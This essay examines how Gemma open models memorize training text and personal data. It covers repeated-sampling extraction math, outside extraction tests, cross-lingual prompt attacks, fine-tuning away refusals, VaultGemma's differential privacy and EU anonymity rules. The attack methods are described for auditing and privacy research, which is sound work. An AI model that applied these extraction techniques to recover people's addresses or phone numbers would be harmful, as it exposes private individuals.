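*Gemma* acknowledged leakage of personal information as one of the risks of open models. It added that filters can reduce such risks when a developer offers a model through an API, an interface that sends users' queries to the developer's servers. The Gemma Team released the models without "this layer of defense", so it relied on filtering the training data and testing the models before release. It also called the release irreversible.

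| | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of queries | The developer can set a limit | Only computing power limits it |
| Token probabilities | The developer can hide them | Every user can see them |
| Output filter | The developer can impose one | Each user can leave it out |
| Further training | The developer controls it | Any user can do it |
| Withdrawal | The developer can shut the model down | Existing copies remain |

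Both reports conclude that releasing the weights would have a negligible effect on overall risk, because larger and more capable models were already available. This argument is reasonable for disinformation, since a propagandist could use another model. It is weaker for personal data, because a more capable model exposes a person's address only if it has memorized that address too.

Much of the training text came from web pages, which an attacker could search directly, so releasing the weights adds less privacy risk while those pages are online. But if a page's owner deletes it, downloaded copies of the model may still produce an address that was on it, and Google cannot correct those copies.

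### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Google DeepMind released each Gemma 2 model in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. It trained the tuned versions to follow Google's safety policies, one of which, according to *Gemma 2*, prohibits revealing personal information that could lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers. The team then tested the tuned models with many adversarial requests, and human raters marked the answers that broke a policy. *Gemma 2* reports a significantly lower violation rate overall but no separate figure for personal information.

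The pretrained versions have had no such training, so anyone looking for memorized text can download one without having to get around refusals. The pretrained models are therefore the right ones to test before an open release, and good behaviour by the tuned models is weak evidence about the risk of releasing both.

Tuning also hides memorized text without necessarily erasing it, as Nasr and colleagues showed in their attack on ChatGPT. With published weights, an attacker can also train the model to stop refusing. The Gemma 1 team conceded that it could not prevent malicious fine-tuning, although its terms of use prohibited harmful uses.

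Tuning can also introduce new personal data. For Gemma 2, the team used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. The team filtered the tuning data for certain personal information but published no memorization results for that data.

### When Google published its results

The first version of *Gemma 2*, dated 27 June 2024, accompanied the weights of the 9B and 27B models but had no section on memorization. The 31 July version added one, so the weights had been public for almost five weeks before outsiders could read the memorization results.

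The team may have had the results in June and left them out of the first version, so the delay shows only that they were published late. Google's online model card for Gemma 2, a short public description of the models and their tests, lists an automated memorization test that covered the exposure of personal information. It describes the results as "within acceptable thresholds" for internal policies, but gives neither the thresholds nor the figures. The card doesn't show when the test took place, because Google has updated it since the launch. For example, it now includes safety scores for the tuned 2B model, which the June report lacked.

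The card could also mislead readers about the filtering by describing the training data, under privacy risks, as "filtered for removal of PII" (personally identifiable information). Elsewhere it refers to removing "certain personal information", which is more accurate because the scan of Gemma 2's memorized outputs still flagged some lower-severity personal data.

Google has since published less about these risks. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, contains no memorization test and no scan for personal data. The team writes that it filtered the training data to reduce recitation and remove certain personal information, but the report's list of content that the safety policies aim to prevent no longer includes revealing personal information. Google may have tested Gemma 4 without publishing the results, but the report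 does not show whether the decline in memorization from Gemma 1 to Gemma 3 continued.

### The effect of repeated attempts

The Gemma tests report whether a model reproduces a passage in a single attempt, whereas someone who has the weights can try as often as their computing power allows. Hayes and colleagues calculate what difference this makes. If a model has a probability *q* of producing a passage in one attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* independent attempts is

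1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Here 1 − *q* is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − *q*)^*n* is the chance that they all fail. If *q* is 0.01, a single attempt will probably fail, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of success:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

With 299 attempts, the chance reaches 95%. The formula assumes that the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities rather than using greedy decoding.

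Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with public training data. Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a passage correctly. It ranked the correct 37th token second, so it produced a wrong token, and the output never returned to the true text. A greedy test would count the passage as not memorized. With random sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

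The attacker also has to recognise the right output among the wrong ones. That is often possible for telephone and credit card numbers, which can be checked by other means.

Auditors can calculate *q* by feeding the true passage through the model and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token, without generating thousands of outputs. Hayes and colleagues checked this method against 1,000 generated outputs for each of 250 passages, and the results agreed. Google could therefore have reported rates for many attempts with little extra computation. People can also use the published weights to run the calculation on their own text, such as a page containing their address.

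The gap between greedy decoding and repeated sampling grows with model size. On the company emails mentioned earlier, it was about 8 percentage points for Pythia 2.8B and 13 for Pythia 12B. Lucky guesses explain little of this gap. For Pythia 2.8B, 4.4% of the training emails each had at least a 90% chance of being produced within 500,000 attempts, compared with only 0.3% of emails from another collection that was not in its training data.

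A one-attempt greedy test can also overstate the risk if users can make only a few queries. Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 random attempts per passage before the share of passages with at least a 50% chance of appearing matched the share found by the greedy test. A query limit can therefore protect people whose data a hosted model has memorized, but publishing the weights removes that protection.

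Allowing repeated attempts can change which of two models looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate when Hayes and colleagues allowed for repeated sampling. Gemma 2's advantage over Gemma 1 in the one-attempt test might therefore shrink or grow with more attempts. A complete reversal is less likely because the gap Google reports is large.

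### Targeted tests of Gemma models

Hayes and colleagues did not test any Gemma models, but Diwan, Wang and Alabi did in a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They used 14,460 passages from the Pile. In the Pile, each passage occurs at least five times, and its first 50 tokens are always followed by the same text. The passages came from a benchmark of text that a language model is known to be able to generate, so the rates should be far higher than for a random sample.

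| Model | Exact copy, one attempt | Within 10% edit distance, one attempt | Exact copy, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |

Gemma 2 2B's rate of 10.9% is more than a hundred times the 0.1% upper limit Google reported for Gemma 2's average rate in its own test, so an auditor needs both figures.

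The table also gives a rare outside comparison of the two Gemma generations on the same passages. Gemma 2 2B reproduced only a fifth fewer passages than Gemma 1 7B, and its smaller size could account for that difference. The improvement on widely copied text may therefore be much smaller than Google's averages suggest, but comparing two models of such different sizes cannot confirm this.

Attackers can also vary the prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that led up to an email address, telephone number or Twitter handle, translated them into Italian, Spanish, French and German, and used the translations as prompts. Models from the GPT-Neo, Llama and Qwen families still produced some of the personal data, and the attack worked better across languages in models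 with stronger multilingual skills. Success dropped sharply when the researchers paraphrased the prompts, even in English. They did not test Gemma, but their results suggest that testing only the original wording can miss other ways of reaching the same data.

### Why a completed passage does not prove its source

Diwan and colleagues had no access to Google's training data, so they could not confirm that the Gemma models had trained on the passages they completed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) show in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that completing a passage does not prove a model trained on that exact passage. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete word for word. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained new models from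 scratch.

The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. Near-copies that differed by a few characters had often survived the deletion, and other sequences followed a predictable pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. When the researchers deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the share fell to about 1%.

The 40% result suggests that filters and deletion requests may not fully protect privacy. If a developer removes one page with a person's address but keeps a slightly different copy, the next model may still learn the address.

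Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on scrambled versions of texts too recent to have been in Gemma 2's training data. They replaced tokens at random in some versions and changed the case of letters in others. No scrambled version contained a long run of tokens from the original, yet many of the models learned to complete the original word for word. A fine-tuned copy of Gemma can therefore reproduce text that Google never used, so an auditor assessing Google's training has to test the original weights.

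### VaultGemma and differential privacy

Google has also released a model with a mathematical limit on memorization. *VaultGemma* describes this 1-billion-parameter model, which Google trained with differential privacy on the same data as Gemma 2 27B. Google capped each example's contribution to the parameter updates and added random noise to the total, so that no single example could change the model much.

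The limit applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. For any possible result, such as the model producing a certain telephone number,

P(result with the sequence) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the sequence) + δ.

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Since e² is about 7.4, including a sequence in the training data can make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus δ. If a random ten-digit telephone number occurs in only one sequence, a model trained without that sequence would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing the number, and training on the sequence would still keep the chance below 1 in a billion.

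Google ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and found no exact or approximate memorization. By the 3/*n* rule, this puts the average rate for text sampled in that way below about 0.0003%. The protection came at a considerable cost in ability:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
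| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. It trails Gemma 3 most in factual recall, perhaps because a model that can learn little from any single document has trouble with facts that few documents mention. Gemma 3 also had different training data and learned by distillation, which may explain some of the gap.

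The 7.6% that Diwan and colleagues measured does not contradict the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If a telephone number occurs in several sequences, the limit loosens with each copy. Applying the formula once per copy gives these limits for the ten-digit number:

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 7 | about 1 in 7,000 |
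| 10 | about 1 in 18 |
| 12 or more | no limit |

These are worst cases, and the real chance may be far lower. But repetition is common in the training data. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as separate. Text that occurs at least five times in the Pile probably occurs more often in a dataset of 13 trillion tokens.

The guarantee is therefore much more useful to someone whose number appears on one obscure page than to someone whose details are in a leaked database that many websites have copied, although the second person may have more to lose.

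Differential privacy still seems to have helped in the targeted test, where VaultGemma's exact rate was about 30% lower than those of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. But at least one of VaultGemma's completions is hard to explain except by memorization. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, which looks random, the model correctly produced the second half.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the outputs matched real people, but this is weak evidence of memorization because the researchers could not check the training data and a common name can match a real person by chance. They combined six templates with ten names and used greedy decoding, so there were at most 60 different prompts and outputs. The reported rate of 1% is therefore a poor guide to how often other prompts would reveal personal data.

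### When a model counts as anonymous in EU law

EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so it matters whether a model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and asked authorities to decide case by case.

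A model passes the Board's test only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and the other is that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user intended it. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A public model therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can access. Authorities can examine how the developer selected and filtered the training data, how well the model resists known attacks, and what documentation exists.

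The Gemma 2 figures mainly address the risk from queries, and only for text the model repeats almost word for word. They do not cover attacks that reveal whether a person's data was in the training set, or that infer facts about a person without reproducing a passage. They are also averages, whereas the Board wants the risk to be insignificant for every person in the data.

VaultGemma's guarantee comes closer to this standard because it holds for every sequence, including those nobody tested. But it protects individual sequences rather than people, and one person's data may appear in many sequences. If a model failed to meet the standard, data protection law would apply to the model itself, so anyone distributing or using it may need a legal basis, though the failure alone would not make the model illegal.
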